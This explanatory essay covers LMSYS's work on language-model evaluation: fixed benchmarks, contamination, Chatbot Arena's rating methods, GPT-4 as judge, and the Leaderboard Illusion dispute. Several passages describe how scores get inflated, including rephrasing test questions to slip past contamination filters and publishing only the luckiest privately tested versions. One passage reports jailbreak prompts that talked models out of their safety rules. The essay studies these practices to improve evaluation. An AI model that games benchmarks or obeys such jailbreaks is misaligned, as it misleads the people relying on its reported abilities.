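# Hao Zhang's views on how to measure language model quality

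## Hao Zhang's role in evaluation and his criticism of fixed tests

Hao Zhang is a computer scientist and assistant professor at the University of California San Diego, where he runs the Hao AI Lab. In 2023 he co-founded LMSYS, a research group and later a non-profit, which built the chatbot Vicuna and the website Chatbot Arena. Visitors to the site put a question to two unnamed language models and vote for the better answer. The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena. Its founders say it became one of the most cited rankings of language models.

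Zhang works mainly on machine-learning systems, the software that lets large models train and run quickly on limited hardware, rather than on evaluation. His UC San Diego page lists systems projects, such as the serving program vLLM, ahead of his evaluation work. He was a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University from 2014 to 2020, worked for the start-up Petuum from 2016 to 2021, and was a postdoc at UC Berkeley until he moved to San Diego in 2023. The Arena involved both kinds of work, because running it meant keeping more than twenty chatbots answering strangers' questions on a small stock of donated processors. Most of the abstract for Zhang's October 2023 Imperial College London talk, *How to train your Vicuna*, deals with that problem.

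The record of Zhang's evaluation work begins with LMSYS Org's announcement of Vicuna, *Vicuna* (2023), dated 30 March 2023 and signed "The Vicuna Team". Zhang is fourth of six authors on the 3 May 2023 post that introduced the Arena, *Chatbot Arena* by Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), and last of four on a leaderboard update that June, *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 8)* by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues. He is eleventh of thirteen on the June 2023 paper about using language models as judges, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), and eighth of eleven on the March 2024 paper about the Arena, *Chatbot Arena* by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024). He is last on LMSYS-Chat-1M (2024), a collection of a million chatbot conversations; computer scientists usually list the senior author last. His lab's later evaluation work, including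 lmgame-Bench (2025), uses games.

Nearly all of this is joint work, and Zhang has published very little of his own on evaluation. In the Imperial abstract, he describes the Arena as a platform "to evaluate the quality of such models in the wild" and credits the work to the members of LMSYS. The Hao AI Lab's talks page lists him as presenting the Arena at a workshop on open-source AI in March 2024, but the organisers' report, *Open Source Generative AI* (2024), does not attribute individual comments. Reporters usually quote him on systems, as when he told UC San Diego's news service that "our focus is on the infrastructure". By May 2025, LMArena listed him as one of four advisers, with Wei-Lin Chiang and Anastasios Angelopoulos as leads. "Zhang's criticism of fixed tests" therefore means criticism he signed with others, and it is unclear how much of it began with him.

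### Four terms

*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, a survey by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), defines a fixed test, or static benchmark, as a set of prompts, the expected answers, and a rule for scoring a model's output against them. All three stay the same for every model. The fixed test that matters most here is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to professional psychology. The model picks one of four options for each question, and a program compares its choice with the answer key. The score is the percentage of correct answers, which is about 25% for random guessing.

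Contamination means that a model's training data contains test questions or their answers. The model may then score well from memory, like a student who saw the exam beforehand.

The remaining two terms refer to ways of scoring without an answer key. Human preference is a person's choice of the better of two answers. A model judge is a language model that grades or compares other models' answers in place of a person. In 2023, the judge was typically OpenAI's GPT-4.

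### The argument against closed questions

People ask chat assistants open-ended questions, and in the May 2023 launch post, which Zhang signed, Zheng and colleagues said it is very difficult to write a program that judges the quality of the replies. They called two established suites of academic tests, HELM and lm-evaluation-harness, ineffective for such questions. They proposed letting users both ask the questions and judge the replies.

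In the June post, Zheng and colleagues complained more specifically that traditional tests mostly ask closed questions with short answers, which do not resemble typical use of a chatbot. They had some evidence of typical use from the Arena. After running it for two months, they sorted users' prompts into eight main categories: writing, roleplay, information extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, and two kinds of knowledge question, one for science and one for the humanities and social sciences. A multiple-choice exam resembles the two knowledge categories and perhaps some of the mathematics, but it is a poor test of tasks such as writing a cover letter.

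The same post has a table that puts MMLU scores beside ratings computed from about 42,000 Arena votes. In such a rating, a larger gap between two models predicts that the higher one will win more of their direct contests. Five rows, from the version on the group's own site, LMSYS Org's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8*, show how far the two columns can part:

| Model | MMLU score | Rating from votes |
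|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 52.1 | 1061 |
| Koala-13B | 44.7 | 992 |
| RWKV-4-Raven-14B | 25.6 | 950 |
| FastChat-T5-3B | 47.7 | 897 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 826 |

FastChat-T5-3B, a model made by LMSYS itself, scores three points higher on MMLU than Koala-13B, a much larger dialogue model from Berkeley. But Arena users preferred Koala. Its Elo rating from their votes is 95 points higher, which means that it should win about 63 percent of the contests between the two under the standard Elo formula.

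Comparing LLaMA-13B with Vicuna-13B is more informative because the two models differ specifically in their chat behaviour. Vicuna is LLaMA after further training on conversations that users had shared.

That training turned a text predictor into a usable assistant, but it added only five points on MMLU. It added 235 points to the model's vote-based rating, enough for Vicuna to win about four contests in five.

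None of this shows that MMLU measures knowledge badly, since FastChat-T5 may well know slightly more of the material MMLU covers and still write worse replies. The pair is also hand-picked. Across the 19 models for which the table has both figures, the two orderings agree fairly well, with a rank correlation of about 0.8, and GPT-4 comes first on both. They disagree mostly in the lower half, among small open models. RWKV did no better than guessing on MMLU, yet it outranked two models that scored in the high forties. The table cannot show whether this is because MMLU misses what users want or because users do not notice when a fluent model knows very little.

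### What fixed tests still do well

Zhang and his co-authors never proposed dropping fixed tests. They kept a column for MMLU on their leaderboard, under a reminder that every benchmark has limitations. In the paper on model judges, Zheng and colleagues compared several variants of LLaMA and Vicuna on both their new benchmarks and traditional ones, and described the two kinds as complementary. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that tests with an answer key remain the most common method partly because they are inexpensive and reproducible.

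A fixed test produces a score for a new model as soon as someone runs it, whereas votes take time to collect. In the June table, eleven of the 31 models had an MMLU score but no rating from votes, including Vicuna-33B, which LMSYS was releasing in the same post. Anyone with the questions can also repeat the test and check the score, and where a question has one right answer, the score does not depend on anyone's taste.

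The objection so far is about fit, so MMLU can still serve as a measure of exam knowledge. Contamination is a more serious objection, because a leaked test may not measure even that.

### Leaked questions

In March 2023, the Vicuna team listed contamination among the limits of open benchmarks in LMSYS Org's *Vicuna* announcement. They also listed the cost of writing new benchmarks and the fact that good chatbots already answered some test sets too well for people to tell them apart. The May and June posts, which Zhang signed by name, do not mention contamination. Chiang and colleagues raised it again in the March 2024 paper, where they gave three reasons against fixed tests with answer keys: the questions are not open-ended, the test sets can leak over time, and for many complex tasks a definitive answer is hard or impossible to establish. They also acknowledged a predecessor, the 2021 DynaBench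 project, which had already recommended live tests with people in the loop.

For the second reason, they cited *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, a November 2023 study by Zhang's colleagues Shuo Yang, Wei-Lin Chiang, Lianmin Zheng, Joseph Gonzalez and Ion Stoica. Zhang did not co-write the study or its blog version, *Catch me if you can!* by Yang, Chiang and colleagues, but he later co-wrote a paper that relies on the result.

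The study examined the filters that developers use to keep test questions out of training data. These filters usually look for shared runs of text. OpenAI counted an overlap of 13 consecutive words as contamination for GPT-3, and 50 characters for GPT-4. To defeat such filters, Yang and colleagues had a strong model reword each test question, ran the filter on the result, and tried again if the filter caught it. One question in GSM-8K, a test of mathematical word problems, is about a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at two dollars each. In the reworded version, the ducks "produce" eggs and she "consumes" three at her morning meal. The numbers and the answer, 18 dollars, are the same, but a filter that looks for ten shared words in a row does not flag the question.

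They then trained small models on the reworded questions. Llama-2-13B rose from 54.8 to 85.9 on MMLU, about level with the 86.4 that LMSYS had listed for GPT-4, and from 28.7 to 95.3 on GSM-8K. CodeLlama-13B, a coding model of the same size, rose from 36.0 to 81.1 on the programming test HumanEval, where GPT-4 scored 67.0. Llama-2-13B scored 80.9 on MMLU even when it was trained on the questions translated into Chinese.

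Yang and colleagues deliberately trained the MMLU models on the reworded test set 16 times, which no developer would do by accident. The results therefore show how leaked questions can affect a score, but don't show much about how inflated any published score was. To look for leaks in real training data, they built a better detector, which retrieves the training items most similar to a test question and then asks GPT-4 whether any of them is the same question in other words. In widely used training collections, including RedPajama-Data-1T and StarCoder-Data, they found overlap with 8 to 18 percent of HumanEval. They also found reworded HumanEval problems in CodeAlpaca, a data set written by a language model, so a developer could pick up test questions without copying the test. They recommended stronger filters and, preferably, fresh exams that are each used only once.

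Later work has made the problem look harder to fix. Chen and colleagues consider some contamination unavoidable as long as people publish tests on the internet and developers train on as much of the internet as they can gather. Many developers also keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot check it. Their survey finds a weakness in each available defence. Marker strings hidden in a test set help only if developers look for them and act honestly. Encryption fails if the key leaks. Withholding the answers protects the test but makes independent checking harder, and searching for overlap afterwards misses reworded copies. Chen and colleagues count reworded questions as contamination, but others dispute this because a model that answers one may be reasoning as well as remembering.

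*Static Benchmarks Are Broken*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that reordering the answer options, rewording the question or adding a distracting detail sharply lowers scores on MMLU and GSM-8K, even when the question's meaning stays the same. Memorised test items would produce such a drop, but so would brittleness in a model that had never seen the test, and the drop alone doesn't show which is the cause. I think the safer conclusion is that, in either case, the original score overstates what the model can reliably do.

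The paper's proposed solution is to generate new questions during testing, though Chen and colleagues found that no existing test of this kind fully met their criteria.

Contamination alone is not a reason to use human votes, because a test can avoid old leaks by using fresh questions with known answers. Chiang and colleagues classified tests by whether their questions are fixed or live, and by whether the score depends on a known answer or on preference. MMLU has fixed questions and known answers, while the weekly programming contests on Codeforces have fresh questions and known answers. MT-Bench, the group's own set of 80 questions for model judges, replaces the answer key with a judge's preference, but its questions are fixed and public, so it is as exposed to leaks as MMLU. Only the Arena combines live questions with scores based on preference. The reason for giving up the answer key,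 which dates from May 2023, is that much of what people ask a chatbot has no single right answer.

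## Human votes as the standard and model judges as the substitute

When a test has no answer key, someone has to decide which reply is better. In LMSYS Org's June 2023 leaderboard post, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues called human preference "the gold standard" but "notoriously slow and expensive to collect". Both of the group's methods address this problem. Chatbot Arena reduces the expense by collecting votes from people who come to use the chatbots for free. MT-Bench uses GPT-4 as the judge instead of people, and the group checked how often its votes matched theirs.

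In the paper on model judges, from the same month, Zheng and colleagues make the more modest claim that human evaluation is the gold standard for assessing human preferences. This is hard to dispute, since the way to learn what people prefer is to ask them. Zhang has also put his name to the bolder claim that preference shows how good a chatbot is. The same paper calls human preferences "a direct measure of a chatbot's utility" in open-ended conversation, and 2024 conference slides that list Zhang as an author call human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". Most of the objections concern this bolder claim.

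### How a vote becomes a rating

A visitor to the Arena types any prompt; the site suggests none because its makers want varied questions. The platform chooses two models, which answer side by side as Model A and Model B. The visitor can keep chatting until they prefer one, though conversations average only 1.3 turns. The visitor then votes that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. The platform filters out conversations that contain words such as "GPT" or "Anthropic", since a model that names its maker is no longer anonymous. Chiang and colleagues asked voters to choose between two answers rather than score them, because thousands of strangers would not share a scoring scale.

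In the May 2023 launch post, Zheng and colleagues wanted three properties from a system built on such comparisons. The first was scalability: it should handle many models even when there are too few votes to cover every pair. (Fifty models make 1,225 pairs.) They also asked for incrementality, meaning that a new model should need relatively few trials, and for a unique order, so that for any two models the system can say which ranks higher or that they tie. They chose the Elo system from chess, which predicts a contest from the gap between two ratings:

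chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

On the first leaderboard, based on 4,700 votes, Vicuna-13B had a rating of 1169 and Stanford's Alpaca-13B had 1008. The predicted win rate depends only on the gap between the two ratings, which was 161 points. Ten to the power of −161/400 is about 0.40, and 1 divided by 1.40 is about 0.72, so Vicuna should win about 72 percent of its contests with Alpaca. By June, when GPT-4 and Claude were on the leaderboard, Vicuna had dropped to 1061 and Alpaca to 930, but Vicuna's predicted win rate against Alpaca had fallen only to 68 percent.

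After each vote, both ratings change:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of each rating change. The Arena's code used K = 4, according to *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), a walkthrough of the calculation. If Vicuna beats Alpaca, it gains 4 × (1 − 0.72), or about 1.1 points, and Alpaca loses the same amount. If Alpaca wins, Vicuna loses about 2.9 points, because the result was more surprising. With K = 32, Vicuna would lose about 23 points. A large K lets a new model's rating rise quickly but makes every rating less stable.

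This method gives recent votes more weight than old ones, which suits chess players because they improve and decline. LMSYS's December 2023 update explained that it suits language models badly because most of them never change after release and the platform holds the full record of votes. The blog post *you dont know lmsys* shows that processing the same votes in reverse order produces a quite different ranking. LMSYS first dealt with this by shuffling the votes 1,000 times, which steadied the scores but left the error margins too wide.

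It then switched to the 1952 Bradley-Terry model, which uses the same curve as Elo but treats each model's strength as a single fixed number. Bradley-Terry finds the strengths that make the whole record of votes most likely, so the order of the votes no longer matters. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) add that Elo scores, which are updated after each vote, never settle on a model's true strength, whereas Bradley-Terry scores do, if one exists. The 2024 Arena paper, which Zhang co-authored, justifies the change in one line, on the grounds that Bradley-Terry is better for statistical estimation.

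The rankings barely changed. The benefit was in the error margins, which Chiang and colleagues used to set the rankings. They ranked one model above another only if their margins did not overlap. They also began choosing which models to pair by how much the next vote would reduce the uncertainty. In a simulation based on past votes, this method needed 4,400 votes to estimate the models' win rates against each other to a set precision, compared with 6,800 for random pairing. For the overall scores, it needed 16,400 votes, slightly fewer than the 17,200 for random pairing.

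Bradley-Terry assumes that models stay the same, so LMSYS began to list dated versions of GPT-4 separately. The March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version scored 1152. LMSYS could not tell whether users really preferred the older model or whether the voters and their prompts had changed in between.

### Voters against experts

Chiang and colleagues also checked whether anonymous voters choose well. They gave graduate students at Berkeley 160 random battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B, and between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The students, who did not know which model was which, checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

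Voters agreed with an expert 73 to 83 percent of the time. The two experts agreed with each other on 90 percent of the Llama battles and 79 percent of the GPT-3.5 battles. Chiang and colleagues attributed the experts' disagreements mostly to prompts with no right answer, and the voters' extra disagreements mostly to mistakes and overlooked factual errors. They concluded that the votes were of decent quality.

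That seems fair, but the voters' errors favored the weaker model. Voters gave GPT-4-Turbo 81 percent of its contests with Llama, while the experts gave it 87 and 89 percent. Under the Elo formula, that is a gap of about 255 points instead of 330 to 370. Careless voting appears to narrow the gaps between ratings without necessarily changing their order. Both pairings also matched a very strong model with a clearly weaker one, so the check provides little evidence about close contests at the top of the table.

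### GPT-4 in the voter's place

LMSYS Org used a model as a judge before the Arena existed. For the March 2023 announcement of Vicuna, on which Zhang was one of two corresponding authors, it had GPT-4 write 80 questions, then read two chatbots' answers together and score each out of ten. Vicuna's total was 638, or 92 percent of ChatGPT's 693, and the "90%* ChatGPT Quality" in the post's title came from this result. The asterisk led to a note that described the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific".

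The scores support the note, since Vicuna totalled 638 when GPT-4 judged its answers alongside ChatGPT's but 704 when it judged them alongside Alpaca's. A point was therefore not a fixed unit, and scoring 92 percent of ChatGPT's total did not mean having 92 percent of its quality. The team also noticed that GPT-4 was poor at judging code and mathematics.

The MT-Bench paper was the systematic follow-up. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 new two-part questions by hand. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models, from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, answered the questions. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs, and the people cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 also judged 3,000 battles on which Arena users had already voted. Zheng and colleagues defined agreement as the chance that two randomly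 chosen judges, one of each type, give the same verdict on a random question.

| Judges compared | All verdicts (chance: 33%) | Ties left out (chance: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and an expert, MT-Bench | 66% | 85% |
| Two experts, MT-Bench | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and an Arena voter | 64% | 87% |

The MT-Bench rows cover the first question of each pair; the follow-ups gave similar results. The paper's headline result, that GPT-4 and humans agree more than 80 percent of the time, as often as two humans do, comes from the right-hand column. That column excludes ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. In the top row, these exclusions remove 484 of 1,343 comparisons.

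GPT-4 also didn't prove a better judge than people just by agreeing with them 85 percent of the time, when they agreed with each other 81 percent of the time. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge who says A agrees with two of the three people. Zheng and colleagues explain this in an appendix, where they put the ceiling for any judge at about 90 percent, which GPT-4 came close to. Its agreement with people ranged from 70 percent for evenly matched models to nearly 100 percent for lopsided pairs, so it was least dependable on the close comparisons that matter most for a ranking.

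### The judge's biases and their remedies

To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, showed a judge both answers, and then swapped their order. GPT-4's verdict stayed the same 65 percent of the time, GPT-3.5's 46 percent and Claude-v1's 24 percent. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. The test was deliberately hard, since the two answers were nearly alike. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, its verdicts were consistent 99 percent of the time. Consistency also varied by subject. It was 86 percent for mathematics and coding, but only 42 percent for writing and 36 percent for the humanities, two subjects whose open questions were the reason for using a judge.

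They asked the judge twice, reversing the order of the answers, and counted a win only if it picked the same answer both times. This removes the advantage of going first but produces more ties. They also tried showing GPT-4 three sample judgments. Consistency rose from 65 to 77.5 percent, but agreement with humans hardly changed and each call cost four times as much, so they left the samples out.

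To test for verbosity bias, they took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of the list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer 91 percent of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9 percent of the time. The paper has no separate fix. The standard prompt includes an instruction to ignore length, and the practical solution was to use GPT-4.

Zheng and colleagues said their data could not settle whether model judges favour their own answers, a bias called self-enhancement, and they offered no remedy for it. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 percent higher than humans gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25 percent higher, but both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself.

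More strangely, GPT-4 misjudged answers to math problems that it could solve. One problem was to find the total cost of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. Asked directly, GPT-4 gave the right answer, $280. Asked to compare two wrong answers, $115 and $295, it recalculated the total as $295 and declared that answer correct. With the standard prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to solve the problem first cut this to 6, though it sometimes copied a mistake from the answers into its own working. The number fell to 3 when GPT-4 solved the problem without seeing the answers and was then shown its solution while it judged them.

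The June post, which Zhang signed, says that model judges "should be used carefully" and can still make errors, especially in mathematics and reasoning. The paper adds that it largely neglects safety and combines accuracy, relevance and creativity into one score.

### Style and substance

GPT-4 is used as a judge because it agrees with people, so it can be only as good a guide to quality as they are. The Arena paper's expert check is mildly reassuring, because GPT-4 agreed with the fact-checking students 76 to 81 percent of the time, about as often as the voters did. But voters and model judges can share a weakness. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave crowd workers, experts and language models deliberately flawed answers to judge, and found a bias towards leniency on factual errors.

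In August 2024, the Arena's team measured how much style affects its votes. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, added four features to the Bradley-Terry calculation: the length of an answer and its numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. Zhang was not a contributor. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values, so 20 extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one. The calculation estimates how much of a model's success comes from these features and excludes that part from the model's score.

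Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. After controlling for style, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. A version of GPT-4o stayed first.

LMSYS also defended the original votes, arguing that how a model says something is part of what people prefer. It warned that the correction may remove too much, because working through a problem step by step makes an answer both longer and better, and data from ordinary votes cannot separate the two effects. Both replies are reasonable, but the first is hard to reconcile with the correction itself, since there would be nothing to correct if preference were the whole of quality. By publishing a second ranking, the team in effect accepted that votes are evidence about quality and can mislead. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and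 Li, 2025) has since added emoji and emotional tone to the corrections, with the same warning about hidden causes.

The evidence for model judges is less favorable. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) asked whether training methods that improve a model's ratings from model judges also improve its results on more concrete measures. They built a large collection of standard tests and found that the judges' preferences did not correlate with the results.

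The MT-Bench paper had already reported a case of this. Zheng and colleagues trained one version of Vicuna-7B on just 3,000 selected conversations and another on the full set. GPT-4 scored them almost equally, at 5.95 and 6.00, while LLaMA-7B without this training scored 2.74. On MMLU, the first version got 37.3 and the second 47.1. They took this to mean that a small data set can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 rates highly. Votes and MMLU may have agreed fairly well on the 2023 leaderboard because its models differed greatly in strength, and stronger models tend to have both more knowledge and more appeal. When developers tune one model to please a judge, its appeal can rise without a matching rise in knowledge.

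In its defence, the paper also recommended capability tests, and proposed reference answers for questions that have a right answer. Having the judge work out its own answer first is not always enough. *JudgeBench* (2024) tested a GPT-4o judge that did this, and it scored between 51 and 75 percent depending on the category, where guessing between two answers would score 50. Newer judges may do better, but *FairJudge* (2026), a paper on reducing judges' biases, still lists robustness and generalisation among the open problems.

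### Whose preference, and when

A single ranking also assumes that voters want roughly the same thing. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 frequent Arena voters. They found that these rankings correlated with the overall ranking at an average of 0.43 under Elo and only 0.04 under Bradley-Terry, and concluded that the overall ranking fails most users.

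People surely differ, but these figures probably overstate how much. Some voters cast only 25 votes across about 20 models, or two or three contests per model. Bradley-Terry ratings are unreliable with so little data, because a model that has won its only two contests gets an infinite rating. The wide gap between the two methods' results suggests that much of the disagreement among voters is noise.

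Voters may also change over time, which was one of LMSYS's guesses about GPT-4 in 2023. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this on 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only models with fixed versions, so any change in the votes on a given pair of models would come from the voters, the prompts or the website.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1 percent across all the votes studied. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had met often in both years. Controlling for the prompts' language, content and difficulty barely reduced the trend, which also persisted in the periods between changes to the website. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. The models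 also improved, and one drawn from August 2024 would be expected to score 78 percent against one from May 2023. Yet users rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6 percent of the time) as at the start (19.4 percent).

This partly supports the method Zhang and his colleagues chose, which was to ask voters which answer is better. When voters did pick a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, with no trend over the year. That made the method a steadier measure than asking whether an answer is good enough. But ratings that count "both are bad" as a tie, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu's do, will show smaller gaps between models as voters grow pickier. The stronger model's share had also dipped during 2023, when there were few votes.

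Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated the drift from contests between other fixed models, which let them remove most of it from one model's results. They could not tell whether voters had raised their standards or begun to read more closely. They also identified voters by network address, which several people can share.

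## Open platforms, shared data and the dispute over Chatbot Arena

Each Arena vote needs answers from two large models, and in 2023 LMSYS had to produce most of them on a few donated GPUs. Zhang treated running the models on so little hardware as part of the evaluation problem. In the summary of his talk at Imperial College London, he named two techniques that made this possible, vLLM and AlpaServe, both of which he co-authored.

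### Making the Arena affordable

A chatbot writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using stored data about all the earlier tokens. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, calculated that a model with 13 billion parameters can need 1.6 gigabytes of memory to store this data for one long conversation. A 40-gigabyte GPU has about 12 gigabytes left after loading such a model, enough for seven long conversations.

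Older programs reserved the most memory a conversation could need at the start, in one unbroken stretch, because the length of the answer was not known in advance. Only 20 to 38 percent of that space held useful data. vLLM instead divides the memory into small blocks, as an operating system does, and assigns a new block only when the last one is full. The blocks can be anywhere in memory because a table records which conversation each belongs to. More conversations then fit on a GPU, and vLLM handled two to four times as many requests as the best earlier systems without changing the quality of the answers.

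Zhang wrote the part about the Arena in *vLLM*, the post by Kwon, Li and colleagues that launched the program of the same name. He reported that the program handled an average of 30,000 requests a day for LMSYS, with a peak of 60,000, and had halved the number of GPUs needed for that traffic.

*AlpaServe* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) deals with uneven demand. If two models each have their own GPU, a rush of requests for one model creates a queue while the other GPU sits idle. *AlpaServe* splits each model across the two GPUs, so that both can work on whichever model is busy. In the paper's example, four requests for the same model arrive together and each takes one unit of time. On a single GPU they finish after one, two, three and four units, an average of 2.5. With the models split, the average is 1.85, even though passing work between the GPUs makes each request 10 percent slower.

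The benefit grows when demand is lopsided. When 80 percent of requests were for one of two models, splitting cut the average wait to less than a sixth. The benefit disappears when every model is busy or when each GPU has room for all the models. Demand on the Arena's site was lopsided, since Vicuna-13B alone accounted for almost half of the million conversations that LMSYS later released.

The project remained insecure despite cheaper computing. Nathan Lambert (2024), in *ChatBotArena*, reported that Zhang said the Arena almost died for lack of support a few months after its launch. Lambert paraphrased the remark and gave no details, but the timing is consistent with LMSYS's public search for sponsors in September 2023, four months after the launch. By May 2024, Lambert considered the Arena well supported.

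### What LMSYS released

LMSYS published the software behind Chatbot Arena as FastChat, which includes the web pages, the program that serves the models and the code that computes the rankings. Anyone could inspect it or use it to run a rival arena. LMSYS also released 33,000 Arena conversations with users' votes.

Its largest release was a collection of one million conversations with 25 models, which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) described in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*. Zhang is listed last, but the three senior authors are in alphabetical order, according to a note in the paper, so his position does not mean that he led the work. The conversations came from about 210,000 network addresses between April and August 2023. Most were ordinary chats with a single model, and the collection contains no votes. Users consented by accepting the site's terms of use.

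The team tried to remove conversations that contained personal information but otherwise filtered very little. They kept duplicates to preserve the real pattern of use. They also kept unsafe conversations for safety researchers and included labels from OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged about 5 percent of all conversations but missed other unsafe ones.

Zheng and colleagues tried four uses for the data:

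- They trained a small Vicuna model to detect harmful messages. Given one example, it scored 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.69 for GPT-4, though the test had only 110 messages.
- They collected 50 attempts to talk models out of their safety rules. These worked on Llama-2-13B-chat 16 percent of the time and on Alpaca-13B 74 percent of the time.
- They trained Llama-2-7B on 45,000 of the conversations, and it came close to Vicuna on both MMLU and MT-Bench.
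- They built a new test, Arena-Hard-200, from the 200 user prompts that three models rated most demanding. GPT-4 graded the answers.

The last use turns live questions back into a fixed test, which can leak into training data. Training on the conversations carries a related risk because, as Zheng and colleagues warned, the conversations may include questions from MMLU and MT-Bench.

### Why LMSYS held back most of the votes

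Published prompts can leak into training data, but if LMSYS publishes nothing, outsiders have to take the ranking on trust. In March 2024, LMSYS adopted a compromise. It kept all the code public but would periodically share only 20 percent of the votes, with their prompts and answers, to limit leaks and overfitting, which here means tuning a model to the Arena's particular questions and voters.

An outsider can recompute the ranking from a random fifth of the votes, but the error margins will be about 2.2 times as wide as with all of them. This sample is large enough to reveal a large error in the ranking, though not to check which of two close models is ahead.

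The policy also let developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels. LMSYS would privately give the developer the rating and a sample of the votes. The developer could withdraw the model at any time. Only publicly available models would appear on the leaderboard.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Arena's practices favoured a few large companies. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard and had complained to the organisers about how rarely one of them appeared. The team combined records of two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also sampled about 5,800 battles themselves between January and March 2025 to find models that were being tested.

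"The Leaderboard Illusion" found 27 private Meta models in the run-up to Llama 4's release, ten from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

Private testing matters because a rating based on a limited number of votes is partly luck. A company that tests 20 versions and publishes only the highest score will tend to publish a lucky one. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues estimated the gain from testing 20 versions at about 50 points, a lead that would normally mean winning 57 percent of contests. That estimate appears in the text of their May 2025 revision, but a summary box in the same revision still gives a much higher one, about 100 points for ten versions.

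"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports a test on the Arena itself. Two identical copies of a small Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Their second complaint was that the Arena's data was shared unequally. A company that runs its own model for the Arena sees every prompt sent to that model, so the 20 percent limit mainly restricts everyone else. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models, whose developers let others download them, had together received 29.7 percent. One cause was that the site showed some models more often than others. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34 percent of battles, whereas the highest figure for the start-up Reka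 was 3.3 percent.

For "The Leaderboard Illusion", researchers trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data to see what the data was worth. They tested the models on a later, 500-question version of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4o compared the models' answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
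| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled and the MMLU score fell slightly. Repeated questions may explain some of the advantage, since 7.3 percent of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

### Arena's reply and what remains disputed

Arena replied on 9 May 2025 that the size of the simulated gain depended on how widely the critics had chosen to spread the versions' scores. It calculated that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. A model with an 11-point lead over another would be expected to win about 51.6 percent of their contests.

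The two estimates seem to measure different things. If the versions are equally good, the winner's lead comes from luck and will shrink as new votes arrive, whereas a lead based on voters' real preference will last. Arena counts a lasting lead as a real improvement and says that helping developers find their best model is part of its job. Singh and colleagues still consider such a lead unfair to a rival that submits only one version, and think it may reflect the tastes of Arena voters more than general quality. They could not measure how much Meta or Google had actually gained because they did not have the private models' final scores. Arena could resolve that by publishing the scores.

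Arena had been listing privately tested models once they had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing, so a model's first public score could be based on the same votes that had led its developer to choose it. As a concession, Arena promised to mark such scores as provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes, but only if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel.

Arena also pointed out, correctly, that the error ranges of the two identical copies overlap. The ranges of the two different versions overlap too, so the experiments do not show a reliable difference in strength. But this does not answer the complaint, because a company that publishes its best score is exploiting random variation within those ranges.

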